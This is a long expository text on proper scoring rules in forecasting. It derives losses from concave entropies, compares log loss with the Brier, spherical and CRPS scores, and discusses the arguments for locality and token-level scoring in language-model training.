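Strictness depends on whether a plane can touch the graph of $H$ at more than one point. If the plane of $q$ also touches the graph at another truth $p$, the graph cannot rise above the plane between the two points, and concavity prevents it from falling below. So $H$ is straight along that segment and not strictly concave. Conversely, if $H$ is straight along a segment, a plane that supports it in the middle touches it along the whole segment, so the middle report has the same expected loss as an honest report when the truth is at either end.

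McCarthy stated the theorem in 1956, in the paper that also announced that the logarithm is unique. Forbes (2012), in *Compatible Weighted Proper Scoring Rules*, credits the first proof to Hendrickson and Buehler in 1971. Leonard Savage published a version he called "figurative" the same year. Gneiting and Raftery made Savage's version rigorous, allowing an infinite loss when the forecaster gave zero probability to what happened. They also extended the theorem to general outcome spaces, with a proof of a few lines.

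The theorem also explains why the linear loss fails although it has the same entropy as the Brier score. The entropy must be concave, and the plane for each report must also support it. Under the linear loss, the plane for the report $(0.5, 0.3, 0.2)$ meets the dome at the right point but has the wrong tilt, so it cuts through the dome. At $(0.4, 0.3, 0.3)$, the dome has a height of 0.66 and the plane a height of 0.65, so a forecaster with that belief lowers their expected loss by reporting $(0.5, 0.3, 0.2)$ instead. The Brier score's plane for the same report has a height of 0.68 there, above the dome.

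### From an entropy to a loss

A smooth dome has only one supporting plane at each interior point, the tangent plane. To find the loss for outcome $i$, start at the height $H(q)$ and follow the tangent plane to corner $i$. On the way $q_i$ rises to 1 and every other probability falls to zero, so the height at the corner is

$$L(q, i) = H(q) + H_i(q) - \sum_j q_j H_j(q),$$

where $H_i$ is the partial derivative of $H$ with respect to $q_i$.

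Taking a partial derivative means varying one probability while holding the others fixed, so the formula requires values of $H$ for lists that do not sum to one. Any smooth extension of $H$ to such lists gives the same loss. Any two extensions agree on the triangle, so their partial derivatives at a point of the triangle can differ only by an amount common to all outcomes, which cancels in the formula.

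Hendrickson and Buehler chose the extension that doubles when all the weights double. Euler's theorem then gives $\sum_j q_j H_j = H$, so the recipe reduces to $L(q, i) = H_i(q)$. For the Brier score, with weights $\alpha_i$ and total $T$, the extension is $T - \sum_j \alpha_j^2 / T$, and its derivative in $\alpha_i$ is the Brier score of the normalised weights. Hendrickson and Buehler's theorem also covers densities. Ovcharov (2015), in *Existence and Uniqueness of Proper Scoring Rules*, adopts their approach and determines when an entropy for densities has a supporting plane and when that plane is unique. These questions are harder for densities because the set of possible reports often has no interior in the usual sense.

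### Shannon, Brier and spherical

For Shannon entropy, $H = -\sum_j q_j \ln q_j$, the partial derivative is $-\ln q_i - 1$ and $\sum_j q_j H_j = H - 1$. The recipe gives

$$L(q, i) = H - \ln q_i - 1 - (H - 1) = -\ln q_i.$$

For $H = 1 - \sum_j q_j^2$, the partial derivative is $-2q_i$, and the resulting loss is the Brier score, $1 - 2q_i + \sum_j q_j^2$. At the usual weather probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, $H$ is 0.62, the partial derivatives are −1, −0.6 and −0.4, and $\sum_j q_j H_j$ is −0.76. The loss on a dry day is therefore 0.62 − 1 + 0.76 = 0.38.

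The spherical rule comes from $H = 1 - \lVert q \rVert$, where $\lVert q \rVert = \sqrt{\sum_j q_j^2}$ is the length of the report as an arrow from the origin. Its partial derivative is $-q_i / \lVert q \rVert$, so $\sum_j q_j H_j = -\lVert q \rVert$ and

$$L(q, i) = 1 - \frac{q_i}{\lVert q \rVert}.$$

The spherical rule gets its name because dividing a report $q$ by its Euclidean length puts it on a sphere of radius 1. The expected loss is $1 - \lVert p \rVert \cos\theta$, where $\theta$ is the angle between $q$ and the true distribution $p$. It is smallest when the angle is zero, which happens only when $q = p$, because two vectors that point the same way and both sum to one are identical. Waghmare and Ziegel trace the rule to work in psychology in 1964.

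These are the losses of the honest weather forecaster under the three rules:

| Loss | Dry | Snow | Rain | Expected (entropy) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log loss | 0.693 | 1.204 | 1.609 | 1.030 |
| Brier score | 0.380 | 0.780 | 0.980 | 0.620 |
| Spherical rule | 0.189 | 0.513 | 0.676 | 0.384 |

A family of rules connects the last row to the first. I. J. Good's *pseudospherical* rules replace the squares in the length by powers $\alpha > 1$:

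$$L(q, i) = 1 - \frac{q_i^{\alpha - 1}}{\left( \sum_j q_j^\alpha \right)^{(\alpha - 1)/\alpha}}.$$

With $\alpha = 2$ this is the spherical rule. As $\alpha$ approaches 1 the loss shrinks to zero, but Gneiting and Raftery note that a suitably rescaled version approaches the log score. Dividing by $\alpha - 1$ is one such rescaling, and at $\alpha = 1.01$ it gives a loss of 1.187 on a snowy day, compared with 1.204 for log loss. Every member of the family with $\alpha > 1$ is strictly proper, but with three outcomes none of them is local.

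### Creases, edges and relabelled planes

A concave entropy surface need not be smooth. Misclassification error, which assigns a loss of 1 unless the outcome reported as most probable happens, has the entropy $1 - \max_j q_j$, whose surface consists of three flat faces. All the reports that rate dry most probable share one plane, which is why they receive the same loss. Where two faces meet, as at $(0.4, 0.4, 0.2)$, many planes support the surface, and the designer of the rule may choose any of them.

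At the edge of the triangle, even a smooth entropy can leave the designer a choice of scores. A forecaster who reports $(0.6, 0.4, 0)$ has a Brier score of 1.52 if it rains. The designer could raise that to 100 without losing propriety, because someone who believes that rain is impossible would expect the same loss as before, and the change only makes the report worse for anyone else. Shannon entropy leaves no such choice. It becomes infinitely steep as the probability of rain approaches zero, so any plane with a finite height at the rain corner would cut through it. Log loss therefore becomes improper if the penalty is finite when an outcome reported as having zero probability occurs. Ovcharov proves that, in general, a boundary point has either infinitely many supporting planes or none.

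An improper loss can also supply the planes. For any loss, the height of the lowest plane above each truth forms a concave surface, because a minimum of planes is concave. Each of those lowest planes supports the surface, but an improper loss attaches some of them to the wrong report. In the correction that Brehmer and Gneiting call *properization*, the forecaster states her probabilities and the scheme scores the report that would be best under those probabilities. This works whenever a best report exists.

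Under the loss $(1 - q_i)^2$, the weather forecaster did best to report about $(0.613, 0.355, 0.032)$. A properized scheme replaces her honest report with this one before scoring it, so her loss is 0.150 if it is dry, 0.416 if it snows and 0.937 if it rains. Her expected loss is 0.387, the same as she could have achieved by distorting the report herself. The same procedure turns the linear loss into misclassification error, so properization does not guarantee strict propriety.

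### Losses with one term for the outcome

Suppose the entropy is a sum with one term per outcome, $H(q) = \sum_j \phi(q_j)$, where $\phi$ is concave. The recipe then gives

$$L(q, i) = \phi'(q_i) + \sum_j \left[ \phi(q_j) - q_j \phi'(q_j) \right].$$

Statisticians call this a *separable Bregman* rule. The first term depends only on the probability assigned to the outcome that occurred, while the sum runs over all outcomes and is the same whichever one occurs. According to *Proper Local Scoring Rules*, no other proper rules consist of a term in $q_i$ plus a term common to all outcomes.

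For the Brier score, $\phi(x) = x - x^2$ and each term in the sum is $q_j^2$. For Shannon entropy, $\phi(x) = -x \ln x$, and

$$\phi(x) - x\phi'(x) = -x \ln x + x \ln x + x = x.$$

The sum is therefore the total of the reported probabilities. Log loss has this common term, as every other separable rule does, but normalisation fixes it at one. If the reports need not sum to one, the term stays in the formula and penalises a larger total, which is why log loss still recovers the true probabilities.

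No other smooth function achieves this. If a separable loss is local, moving probability between snow and rain must not change the loss on a dry day, so it must leave the sum unchanged. That requires $\phi(x) - x\phi'(x)$ to have the form $cx + d$. The solutions are $\phi(x) = -cx \ln x + bx + d$, for which $\phi'(x)$ is $-c \ln x$ plus a constant. The argument covers every smooth local loss, because a loss of the form $f(q_i)$ has entropy $\sum_j q_j f(q_j)$, which is already a sum with one term per outcome.

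The formula also repairs losses. A designer who wants the forecaster's loss to fall with $q_i$ in a particular way can set $\phi'$ equal to that decreasing function, and the formula supplies the missing penalty. For $(1 - q_i)^2$, the repaired loss is, up to a constant,

$$(1 - q_i)^2 + \sum_j \left( q_j^2 - \tfrac{2}{3} q_j^3 \right).$$

The derivative of its expected value with respect to $q_j$ is $2(1 - q_j)(q_j - p_j)$, which changes sign at the true probability $p_j$. The weather forecaster's honest report now has an expected loss of 0.673, compared with 0.706 for the distorted report that was previously best.

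Each outcome may have its own $\phi_j$, so the customer who cares more about snow can double the snow term in the entropy instead of doubling the log loss on snowy days, which led to a dishonest report. With $\phi_j(x) = w_j x(1 - x)$ and weights of 1 for dry, 2 for snow and 1 for rain, the loss is a Brier score that counts the squared gap for snow twice, whatever the weather. The honest forecaster loses 0.47 on a dry day, 1.27 if it snows and 1.07 if it rains, and the honest report is still the only one that minimizes expected loss.

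### Comparing the divergences

A report's divergence is the vertical gap between its plane and the dome, measured above the truth:

$$D(p, q) = H(q) + \sum_i (p_i - q_i) H_i(q) - H(p).$$

Mathematicians call this a *Bregman divergence*. Shannon entropy gives $\sum_i p_i \ln(p_i/q_i)$, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, and the Brier entropy gives the squared distance $\sum_i (p_i - q_i)^2$. For the spherical rule it is $\lVert p \rVert (1 - \cos\theta)$. With the usual weather probabilities as the truth, the divergences of six reports are:

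| Report | Log loss | Brier score | Spherical rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1/3, 1/3, 1/3) | 0.069 | 0.047 | 0.039 |
| (0.6, 0.25, 0.15) | 0.021 | 0.015 | 0.009 |
| (0.25, 0.45, 0.3) | 0.144 | 0.095 | 0.079 |
| (0.8, 0.1, 0.1) | 0.233 | 0.140 | 0.063 |
| (0.5, 0.48, 0.02) | 0.320 | 0.065 | 0.042 |
| (1, 0, 0) | infinite | 0.380 | 0.116 |

The rules use different scales, so scores can only be compared within a column. All three rules rank the honest report first, but they rank the others differently. The report $(0.5, 0.48, 0.02)$ gives the correct probability for dry but nearly rules out rain. It beats $(0.25, 0.45, 0.3)$ under the Brier score and loses to it under log loss, because the Kullback-Leibler divergence depends on ratios and the report understates the chance of rain by a factor of ten. The report $(0.8, 0.1, 0.1)$ loses to $(0.25, 0.45, 0.3)$ under the Brier score but beats it under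 the spherical rule, because it is further from the truth in distance but closer in angle.

The Brier divergence, the squared distance between truth and report, is symmetric. If the truth is $(0.5, 0.3, 0.2)$ and the report is $(0.8, 0.1, 0.1)$, it is 0.14. Swapping truth and report leaves it unchanged but lowers the Kullback-Leibler divergence from 0.233 to 0.197. Gneiting and Raftery cite Savage's result that, with two outcomes, a proper rule's divergence can be symmetric only if it is a linear function of the squared difference.

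Many familiar measures of the gap between two distributions do not come from any proper loss. Waghmare and Ziegel note that in the large family of *f-divergences*, which includes the Hellinger and total variation distances, only the Kullback-Leibler divergence does. If a divergence comes from a proper loss, the difference between two reports' divergences from the truth equals the difference between their expected losses, so it must be a linear function of the truth. Consider the squared Hellinger distance, $\sum_i (\sqrt{p_i} - \sqrt{q_i})^2$, for reports of 0.5 and 0.8 for snow. The first report's distance minus the second's is −0.520 if snow is impossible and 0.375 if it is certain. Linearity would require −0.073 when the true probability is one half, but the actual difference is −0.103. Therefore, no loss computed from the report and the outcome can have this distance as its expected excess.

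## Should a score depend only on what happened?

With three or more outcomes, the case for log loss over other strictly proper losses depends on whether a loss should be local, meaning that it depends only on the probability the forecaster gave to the outcome that occurred. McCutcheon argues that it should be. Other writers want a loss to reflect how the forecaster divided the remaining probability, or how close the outcome was to what she expected.

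### The die that nobody rolled

McCutcheon describes a two-step experiment. An experimenter tosses a coin of unknown bias. If it lands heads, the experiment ends. If it lands tails, she rolls a die, also of unknown bias, and notes whether it shows a six. The three outcomes are heads, tails with a six, and tails without one. Amy reports the probabilities $(0.7, 0.1, 0.2)$ and Beatrice reports $(0.7, 0.15, 0.15)$. They agree about the coin but not about the die. If the die is rolled, Amy's probability of a six is 1/3 and Beatrice's is 1/2.

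If the coin lands heads, Amy and Beatrice both have a log loss of 0.357, but Amy's Brier score is 0.140 and Beatrice's is 0.135. Amy can fairly object that nobody rolled the die, so nothing has shown which of them was right about it.

A defender of the Brier score can reply that propriety concerns averages. If Amy's probabilities are correct, her expected Brier score is 0.460 and Beatrice's is 0.465. But this doesn't explain why Amy should lose more when the coin lands heads. A better reply is to give the coin and the die separate Brier scores, and to score the die only if someone rolls it. Both then score 0.18 after heads, and honest reports still have the lowest expected total. This works because the coin comes before the die. Dry, snow and rain have no natural order, so the designer would have to choose an order, which can affect who wins.

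### Following the evidence

McCutcheon's other argument starts from Bayes's rule. Suppose someone is unsure which of several forecasts gives the true chances, and then it snows. Under the rule, she multiplies her confidence in each forecast by the probability it gave to snow, then rescales. Snow therefore supports one forecast over another exactly when the first gave snow a higher probability, however they divided the rest between dry and rain. If the better-supported forecast should count as more accurate, the loss can depend only on the probability given to snow.

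A referee objected that the argument covers only forecasts that might be true, because if someone already knows that the true chances are one of two particular lists, no evidence can support a third. McCutcheon answers that a loss depends only on the report and the outcome, not on anyone's prior opinions, so whatever holds for forecasts that might be true must also hold for those that cannot be. Selten, who preferred the quadratic rule, accepted that log loss is closely connected to likelihood but still called it "not really recommendable".

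With more than one event, the same principle leads to the logarithm without assuming propriety. Suppose two independent events both happen. One forecaster gave them probabilities $x$ and $y$, and another gave them $xy$ and 1. Both gave the pair of events the probability $xy$, so the evidence favours neither. If their total losses must also be equal, then

$$f(x) + f(y) = f(xy) + f(1).$$

The Brier score does not follow the evidence in this way, as McCutcheon's example of rain in two cities shows. One forecaster gives rain a probability of 1/2 in New York and 1/2 in Tokyo. Another gives it 1/3 in New York and 4/5 in Tokyo. Both forecasters treat the cities as independent, and it rains in both cities. We can score the forecast for each city and add the scores, or score a single forecast over the four combinations of rain and no rain.

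| Scoring method | Forecaster with 1/2 and 1/2 | Forecaster with 1/3 and 4/5 |
|---|---|---|
| Brier score for each city, added | 1.000 | 0.969 |
| Brier score for the four combinations | 0.750 | 0.844 |
| Log loss for each city, added | 1.386 | 1.322 |
| Log loss for the four combinations | 1.386 | 1.322 |

The second forecaster gave rain in both cities a probability of 4/15, slightly more than the first forecaster's 1/4. Her log loss is lower whether we score the cities separately or together. Her Brier score is better when we score them separately but worse when we score them together.

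Even the choice of yes-or-no questions can change which forecaster scores better. We could first ask whether the two cities will have the same weather and then, once that is known, whether it will rain in New York. The second forecaster's probabilities imply answers of 2/5 and 2/3, which lower her total Brier score from 0.969 to 0.942. A third forecaster, with 0.5 for New York and 0.52 for Tokyo, scores 0.961 with either set of questions, so he beats her on the original set but loses to her on the new one. All these methods reward honest answers, so the problem arises only when we compare forecasters who are both wrong to some degree, as they are in most real comparisons.

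### Losses that add over stages

If a forecaster who is certain of the right answer has no loss, then $f(1) = 0$ and the equation becomes

$$f(xy) = f(x) + f(y).$$

*Objective Bayesianism and the Maximum Entropy Principle* (2013) reaches it by a more direct route, while looking for a loss that people could assume when they don't know what their beliefs will cost them. The paper imposes four conditions:

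- full belief in a true proposition has no loss;
- the loss rises strictly as belief in the true proposition falls;
- the loss is local;
- losses on independent propositions add.

The conditions imply that the loss is $-k \ln x$ with $k > 0$. This loss is strictly proper when reports sum to one, although the conditions do not require strict propriety.

The equation alone also allows the irregular solutions mentioned earlier. The proof excludes them using the fact that $f$ is never negative, which follows from the first two conditions. Since $f(y) \ge 0$, we have $f(xy) \ge f(x)$, so the loss never falls as the probability gets smaller. Let $m = f(1/2)$. Applying the equation repeatedly gives $f(2^{-r}) = rm$ for every positive fraction $r$. The number 0.3 lies between $2^{-1.74}$ and $2^{-1.73}$, so $f(0.3)$ lies between $1.73m$ and $1.74m$. Finer fractions narrow the range to a single value,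 $m \log_2(1/0.3)$. The same argument works for any probability. Assuming that $f$ is continuous would also exclude the irregular solutions.

McCutcheon illustrates the addition with a guessing game. Someone thinks of a number from 1 to 1,024, and a player who considers them all equally likely has a log loss of 10 bits (with base-2 logarithms). If she learns that the number is above 512, that answer accounts for 1 bit and leaves 9. If she asks whether the number is above 256, a "no" accounts for 2 bits and leaves 8, while a "yes" accounts for 0.415 bits and leaves 9.585. The losses always add up to 10 bits, whatever questions she asks.

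The aggregation coherence axiom in *Entropy-Regularized Inference* requires the total loss to be the same however a forecast is divided into stages, even when the stages are not independent. Polson and Zantedeschi defend it with examples from economic data, where surveys group incomes into brackets or record high incomes only as above some limit. If the total loss depends on the grouping, a comparison between two models may reflect how the survey recorded the data rather than how well the models predicted.

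Their axiom implies locality, which they list as a separate assumption. We can split the weather forecast into two stages, first "dry or not dry" and then, if it isn't dry, "snow or rain". On a dry day the second stage has nothing left to predict, so it can add only a constant to the score. The total then depends only on the probability given to dry, and the same argument works for snow or rain if we split that outcome off first. The Brier score violates the axiom in this example. With the usual probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, a dry day has a Brier score of 0.38 if we score the three outcomes at once and 0.50 if we score "dry or not dry".

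Requiring losses to add over independent forecasts is a weaker condition and doesn't imply locality. The loss $-\ln q_i + \ln \sum_j q_j^2$ satisfies it, because the sum of squares for the joint forecast is the product of the sums for the two separate forecasts. But this loss depends on the whole report, and it is not proper.

How much the axiom matters depends on the use. Someone who compares forecasts made at different levels of detail needs totals that don't depend on how the outcomes are grouped. A website that scores every user on the same list of answers, fixed in advance, can do without the axiom.

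### Vovk's argument from selectivity

Every loss is local for yes-or-no forecasts, so they need a different argument. Vovk (2015), in *The fundamental nature of the log loss function*, gives one for an algorithm that forecasts an endless sequence of yes-or-no events, one at a time. He compares the algorithm's total loss with that of an ideal strategy that has unlimited computing time. The algorithm is optimal for a sequence if its total loss never exceeds the ideal strategy's by more than some fixed amount.

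Vovk proves that any algorithm that is optimal under log loss is also optimal under every other computable proper loss that meets a condition called mixability, as the Brier and spherical losses do. But some algorithms are optimal under those two losses and not under log loss.

For smooth losses, the function $h(x) = -x f'(x)$, which described all the proper two-outcome losses, also determines which are equally selective. A loss is mixable if $h$ is bounded above, and it is as selective as log loss if $h$ also stays above some positive number. For log loss, $h$ is 1 everywhere. For the squared and spherical losses, $h$ falls to zero as the probability approaches 0 or 1, so these losses give almost the same penalty to a small probability as to a much smaller one.

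Vovk's proof uses an event that never happens. Suppose it never snows in some town, and an algorithm gives snow a probability of $(t + 1)^{-0.6}$ on day $t$. That is about 6% on day 100 and 0.4% on day 10,000. Its total squared loss stays below 4.6, so it is optimal under that loss. Its total log loss is about 99 after 10,000 days and 628 after a million, and grows without limit. Only log loss distinguishes this algorithm from one that lowers its forecasts fast enough to keep both totals bounded.

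Vovk also shows that the advantage disappears if forecasts have to stay between $\varepsilon$ and $1 - \varepsilon$. The same algorithms are then optimal under all the smooth losses his theory covers. His argument therefore matters most for forecasts that may approach certainty, and much less for a website that accepts no forecast below 0.1%. Vovk recommends log loss for testing prediction algorithms, but he acknowledges that the Brier score is popular partly because good algorithms often have an infinite average log loss on large test sets, which many researchers consider unfair.

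### Near misses

Locality is least appealing when the outcomes are numbers. Suppose the temperature is 15 degrees. Two forecasters each gave that value a probability of 0.2, but one put the remaining 0.8 on 14 degrees and the other put it on 5. Both have a log loss of 1.609, although the first forecast was nearly right and the second was probably useless. The Brier score uses all the probabilities, but it also gives both forecasts the same score because it ignores the distances between the outcomes.

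The *continuous ranked probability score* (CRPS) takes distance into account. Let $F(x)$ be the forecast probability that the outcome is at most $x$, and let $y$ be the outcome. The loss is

$$\int \left( F(x) - \mathbf{1}[x \ge y] \right)^2 dx,$$

where $\mathbf{1}[x \ge y]$ is 1 if $x$ is at least $y$ and 0 otherwise. In the example, the first forecaster's $F$ is wrong by 0.8 over a single degree, so her loss is 0.64. The second forecaster's is wrong by the same amount over ten degrees, which gives a loss of 6.4. If a forecaster names a single value with certainty, the CRPS is the distance between that value and the outcome. The score is strictly proper for distributions with a finite mean, and atmospheric scientists use it widely.

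Du (2020), in *Beyond Strictly Proper Scoring Rules*, argues against it. For any forecast, the CRPS is smallest when the outcome falls at the forecast's median, even if the forecast gave that value no probability. Suppose again that the temperature is 15 degrees. One forecaster gave 14 and 16 degrees a probability of 0.5 each, and another gave 15 and 18 degrees 0.5 each. The CRPS is 0.50 for the first and 0.75 for the second. Lower is better, so the first forecaster scores better despite having given the actual temperature no probability. Du calls a score *implausible* if a forecast that gave the outcome less probability can get the better score, however large the ratio between the two probabilities. He finds this property in all the strictly proper scores he considers except log loss.

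Du's definition assumes that only the probability given to the outcome matters, which is the point in dispute. Someone heating a greenhouse may well prefer the first forecast, because it was sure to be within a degree of the truth, while the second had an even chance of being three degrees too high. But if the purpose is to find out which forecaster understands the weather, the first made a claim that the observation proved false.

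His objection about scales doesn't depend on that assumption. Suppose one forecaster predicts exactly 5 mm of rain, another predicts exactly 16 mm, and 10 mm falls. The CRPS is 5 for the first and 6 for the second. If we measure rainfall by its natural logarithm, the scores become 0.69 and 0.47, so the second forecaster scores better. A change of scale shifts every log loss for a density by the same amount, so it never changes the ranking. Giving credit for near misses requires deciding which distances matter, and the CRPS builds that decision into the score.

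The two scores can also disagree about ordinary forecasts. In another of Du's examples, the truth is a normal density with standard deviation 1, and two forecasters have the right mean but the wrong spread. The one who reports a standard deviation of 2 has an expected log loss of 1.74 and an expected CRPS of 0.66. The one who reports 0.5 has an expected log loss of 2.23 and an expected CRPS of 0.61. The forecast that is too wide therefore does better on log loss, and the one that is too narrow does better on the CRPS. Du recommends always including log loss when scoring forecasts, but doesn't ask forecasters to give up other scores.

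### Selten's neutrality and Joyce's convexity

*Axiomatic Characterization of the Quadratic Scoring Rule* (Selten, 1998) derives the quadratic rule from four axioms. According to McCutcheon, log loss satisfies the first three but not the last, neutrality, which requires the divergence to stay the same when truth and report are swapped. Selten imagines two theories, exactly one of which is right, and nobody knows which. He considers it "only fair" that each theory should count as equally far from the truth if it turns out to be the wrong one.

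However, the unequal treatment under log loss reflects a real difference in how quickly observations expose each error. Suppose one theory gives rain a probability of 1% and the other gives it 50%. If the 50% theory is right, reporting 1% adds 1.61 to the expected log loss. If the 1% theory is right, reporting 50% adds only 0.64. These figures are also the average amounts by which each day's observation shifts the log-likelihood ratio towards the right theory. If the 1% theory is wrong, rain will soon provide strong evidence against it, whereas refuting the 50% theory takes a run of dry days. Whether fairness requires a score to ignore this difference depends on what the score is for.

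McCutcheon objects to neutrality with an example that involves no small probabilities. One forecaster gives event A a probability of 1/2 when its true probability is 1/4. Another gives event B a probability of 1/4 when its true probability is 1/2. Each mistake adds 0.125 to the expected Brier score, as neutrality requires. Suppose each forecaster also gives the correct probability for the other event, and both rightly treat the events as independent. When we score the four combinations of A and B together, the extra Brier losses become 0.063 and 0.078. Neither forecaster has made a new mistake, but their extra losses now differ. Under log loss, the extra losses are 0.131 and 0.144 whether we score one event or both.

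The example works against anyone who thinks a correct forecast about an unrelated event should not change the size of a mistake. Selten did not assume this, and someone who shares his view of fairness could respond by scoring each event separately.

The philosopher James Joyce proposed a condition, *convexity*, that conflicts with locality. Convexity requires that if two different reports are equally inaccurate for some outcome, their midpoint is more accurate than either. The reports $(0.7, 0.1, 0.2)$ and $(0.7, 0.2, 0.1)$ should count as equally accurate when the first outcome happens, so $(0.7, 0.15, 0.15)$ must have a smaller loss. The Brier score satisfies this condition, but log loss gives all three reports the same loss.

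Joyce supports the condition with an example in which an urn holds nine white balls and one black. Someone gives black a probability of 0.1, and the ball drawn is black. Joyce thinks we should not advise her to take a pill that will randomly raise or lower that probability by 0.01, because the pill is as likely to move her away from the truth as towards it. McCutcheon agrees, provided the pill also adjusts her probability for white so that the two still sum to one. Log loss supports the same conclusion, since the pill raises her average loss from 2.303 to 2.308.

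He denies that the argument extends to three outcomes. If the first outcome has happened, a pill that shifts probability between the second and third doesn't move her closer to the truth or further from it, so he sees no reason to advise against taking it. Under convexity, that shift counts as harmful on average, which Amy denied in the experiment with the coin and die. Convexity is therefore not an independent reason to reject locality. McCutcheon notes that Joyce himself later treated convexity as optional.

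### Scoring text one token at a time

A local loss also takes less computation. In the knockout tournament with 64 players, a forecaster's log loss for the whole tournament is the sum of her log losses for the 63 matches. A Brier score over all $2^{63}$ possible sets of results would also need her probabilities for matches that never took place. McCutcheon concludes that non-local rules soon become intractable. He somewhat overstates the difficulty, because a forecaster could give a winning probability for each of the 2,016 possible pairings in advance. If those probabilities don't depend on earlier results, a program can add up the squared probabilities of all the sets of results round by round.

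Text has no such shortcut, because the probability of each token (a word or fragment of a word) depends on all the tokens before it. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, there are about $10^{90}$ possible texts of 20 tokens, and computing the Brier score requires summing the squared probabilities of all of them.

In *Language Generation with Strictly Proper Scoring Rules*, Shao and colleagues avoid the sum by scoring each token separately, given the tokens before it, and adding the results. This is the same fix as for the coin and die, and text does have a natural order. The total is strictly proper because a model that gives the right probability to every next token also gives the right probability to every text. For log loss, the total equals the loss for the whole text. For the Brier score, the total is a different rule from the whole-text score, but a computer can evaluate it.

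Shao and colleagues first trained translation and summarisation models from scratch with each rule. The models trained with log loss learned fastest and gave the best results on all three datasets, followed by those trained with the spherical rule and then the Brier score. Shao and colleagues suggest that log loss may have benefited from larger gradients early in training and from settings that earlier researchers had chosen for it.

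The other rules did better as a second step, after training with log loss. On a standard English-to-German test, switching to the Brier score for the last part of training raised the BLEU score, which measures overlap with human translations, from 27.6 to 28.0, and switching to the spherical rule raised it to 28.1. The gains were larger when these rules were used to train LLaMA-7B, a 2023 language model, to follow instructions. Its English-to-German score rose from 25.4 with log loss to 29.2 with the Brier score.

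These gains don't show that the models' probabilities became more accurate. When Shao and colleagues tracked an English-to-German model during the second step, its log score got markedly worse while its translations improved. BLEU measures the text a model produces, so it can rise even when the model's probabilities for other words get worse.

The Brier and spherical rules also did too little to enforce *label smoothing*, a common technique that trains a model to leave a little probability on every token to prevent overconfidence. In an example with 100 possible labels, a model that put no probability on the wrong labels would lose only 0.01 in expected Brier score and 0.0001 under the spherical rule, but its log loss would be infinite. Shao and colleagues therefore added a logarithmic penalty for tokens whose probability fell below the intended minimum. On ten translation tasks, this raised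 the average BLEU score of the Brier version from 33.8 to 34.5.

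## From expected loss to data: when the minimum is not the truth

The derivation assumed that we can compute the expected loss exactly, which requires knowing $p$, and that the forecaster may report any distribution. In practice, someone fitting a forecast has only past outcomes and often uses a formula that can produce only some distributions. Log loss is still strictly proper, but the report with the lowest loss may not be $p$.

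### Fitting a record of outcomes

Suppose the forecaster has a record of 20 days, of which 12 were dry, 5 snowy and 3 rainy. The average log loss of a report $q$ over the record is

$$-0.6 \ln q_1 - 0.25 \ln q_2 - 0.15 \ln q_3.$$

As with the earlier record of 90 days, the best report is the observed frequencies, $(0.6, 0.25, 0.15)$. Any other strictly proper loss gives the same report, because the average loss is an expected loss with the observed frequencies in place of $p$.

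Under log loss, this procedure is *maximum likelihood*, the standard way to fit a statistical model. The likelihood of a report is the product of the probabilities it gave to the 20 outcomes. Dividing the logarithm of that product by −20 gives the average log loss, so the report with the lowest loss has the highest likelihood. The same report also minimises the Kullback-Leibler divergence from the observed frequencies, according to Strimmer Lab's statistics notes, *Evaluation*.

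On these 20 days, the fitted report has an average log loss of 0.938, and the true probabilities have 0.958. On future days, the fitted report's expected loss is 0.021 higher than that of the true probabilities. This excess comes from sampling error, and a forecaster who judges her fit only on the original 20 days will not notice it.

With $K$ possible outcomes and $n$ observations, the excess log loss is typically about $(K-1)/(2n)$. *Nearly Minimax Discrete Distribution Estimation in Kullback-Leibler Divergence with High Probability* (van der Hoeven, Olkhovskaia and van Erven, 2025) explains that $n$ times the excess approaches half the sum of $K-1$ squared standard normal variables. For three outcomes, the excess averages $1/n$, or 0.05 for a 20-day record, and it exceeds $3/n$ in about one long record in twenty. For the Brier score, the average excess is exactly the entropy divided by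 $n$, here $0.62/n$.

### Outcomes missing from the record

A shorter record may contain no rain. If it has 6 dry days and 4 snowy ones, the observed frequencies are $(0.6, 0.4, 0)$, and the fitted report has infinite expected log loss because it gives rain probability 0 although rain is possible. Under the example's true probabilities, about 14% of ten-day records lack at least one kind of weather.

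The usual remedy is to add a small number $\gamma$ to every count before dividing:

$$q_i = \frac{n_i + \gamma}{n + K\gamma}.$$

Laplace's estimate uses $\gamma = 1$, as if the forecaster had seen one extra day of each kind, and gives $(0.538, 0.385, 0.077)$ here. The Krichevsky-Trofimov estimate uses $\gamma = 1/2$ and gives $(0.565, 0.391, 0.043)$. Their expected log losses exceed the minimum by 0.080 and 0.164, respectively. Laplace's estimate does better on this record because rain is fairly common, but the Krichevsky-Trofimov estimate would do better if rain were very rare.

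Van der Hoeven and colleagues cite Catoni's guarantee that the excess of Laplace's estimate, averaged over records, is at most $(K-1)/n$ whatever the true probabilities are. For large $n$, the best possible guarantee for any estimate is about half that. Van der Hoeven and colleagues also prove that the plain frequencies do well, with probability at least $1 - \delta$, if every true probability is at least $32 \ln(K/\delta)/n$. For three outcomes and 95% confidence, the rarest outcome must have an expected count of at least 131, which takes 655 days in the weather example. This requirement is cautious, and the forecaster cannot check it directly because it concerns the true probabilities. Smoothing adds little loss on a long record, so it is the safer choice.

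### When the truth is not among the permitted reports

Now suppose the forecaster knows $p$ exactly but has to use a model. In her model, two independent weather conditions each hold with the same probability $\theta$. The day is dry if neither holds, snowy if one does and rainy if both do. Her report is then a binomial distribution with two trials:

$$q = \left( (1 - \theta)^2, \; 2\theta(1 - \theta), \; \theta^2 \right).$$

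No value of $\theta$ gives $(0.5, 0.3, 0.2)$. Her expected log loss is

$$-1.3 \ln(1 - \theta) - 0.7 \ln \theta - 0.3 \ln 2,$$

which is smallest at $\theta = 0.7/2 = 0.35$. The Brier score is smallest at about 0.2815, and the spherical rule at about 0.27.

| Fitted with | $\theta$ | Report | Excess log loss | Excess Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log loss | 0.35 | (0.4225, 0.455, 0.1225) | 0.057 | 0.036 |
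| Brier score | 0.2815 | (0.516, 0.405, 0.079) | 0.080 | 0.026 |

Log loss and the Brier score are both strictly proper, yet they lead to different reports, and neither report matches the true probabilities. The log-loss fit even rates snow as the most likely outcome. The model cannot give rain a higher probability without taking probability from dry, and log loss penalises a low probability for rain more heavily than the Brier score does.

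*Minimum scoring rule inference* gives the general rule that minimising a proper loss within a model selects the member with the smallest divergence from the truth under that loss. Log loss therefore selects the member nearest the truth in Kullback-Leibler divergence. The log-loss estimate from data is the number of snowy days plus twice the number of rainy ones, divided by $2n$. It settles at 0.35 as $n$ grows, so a longer record does not remove the remaining divergence.

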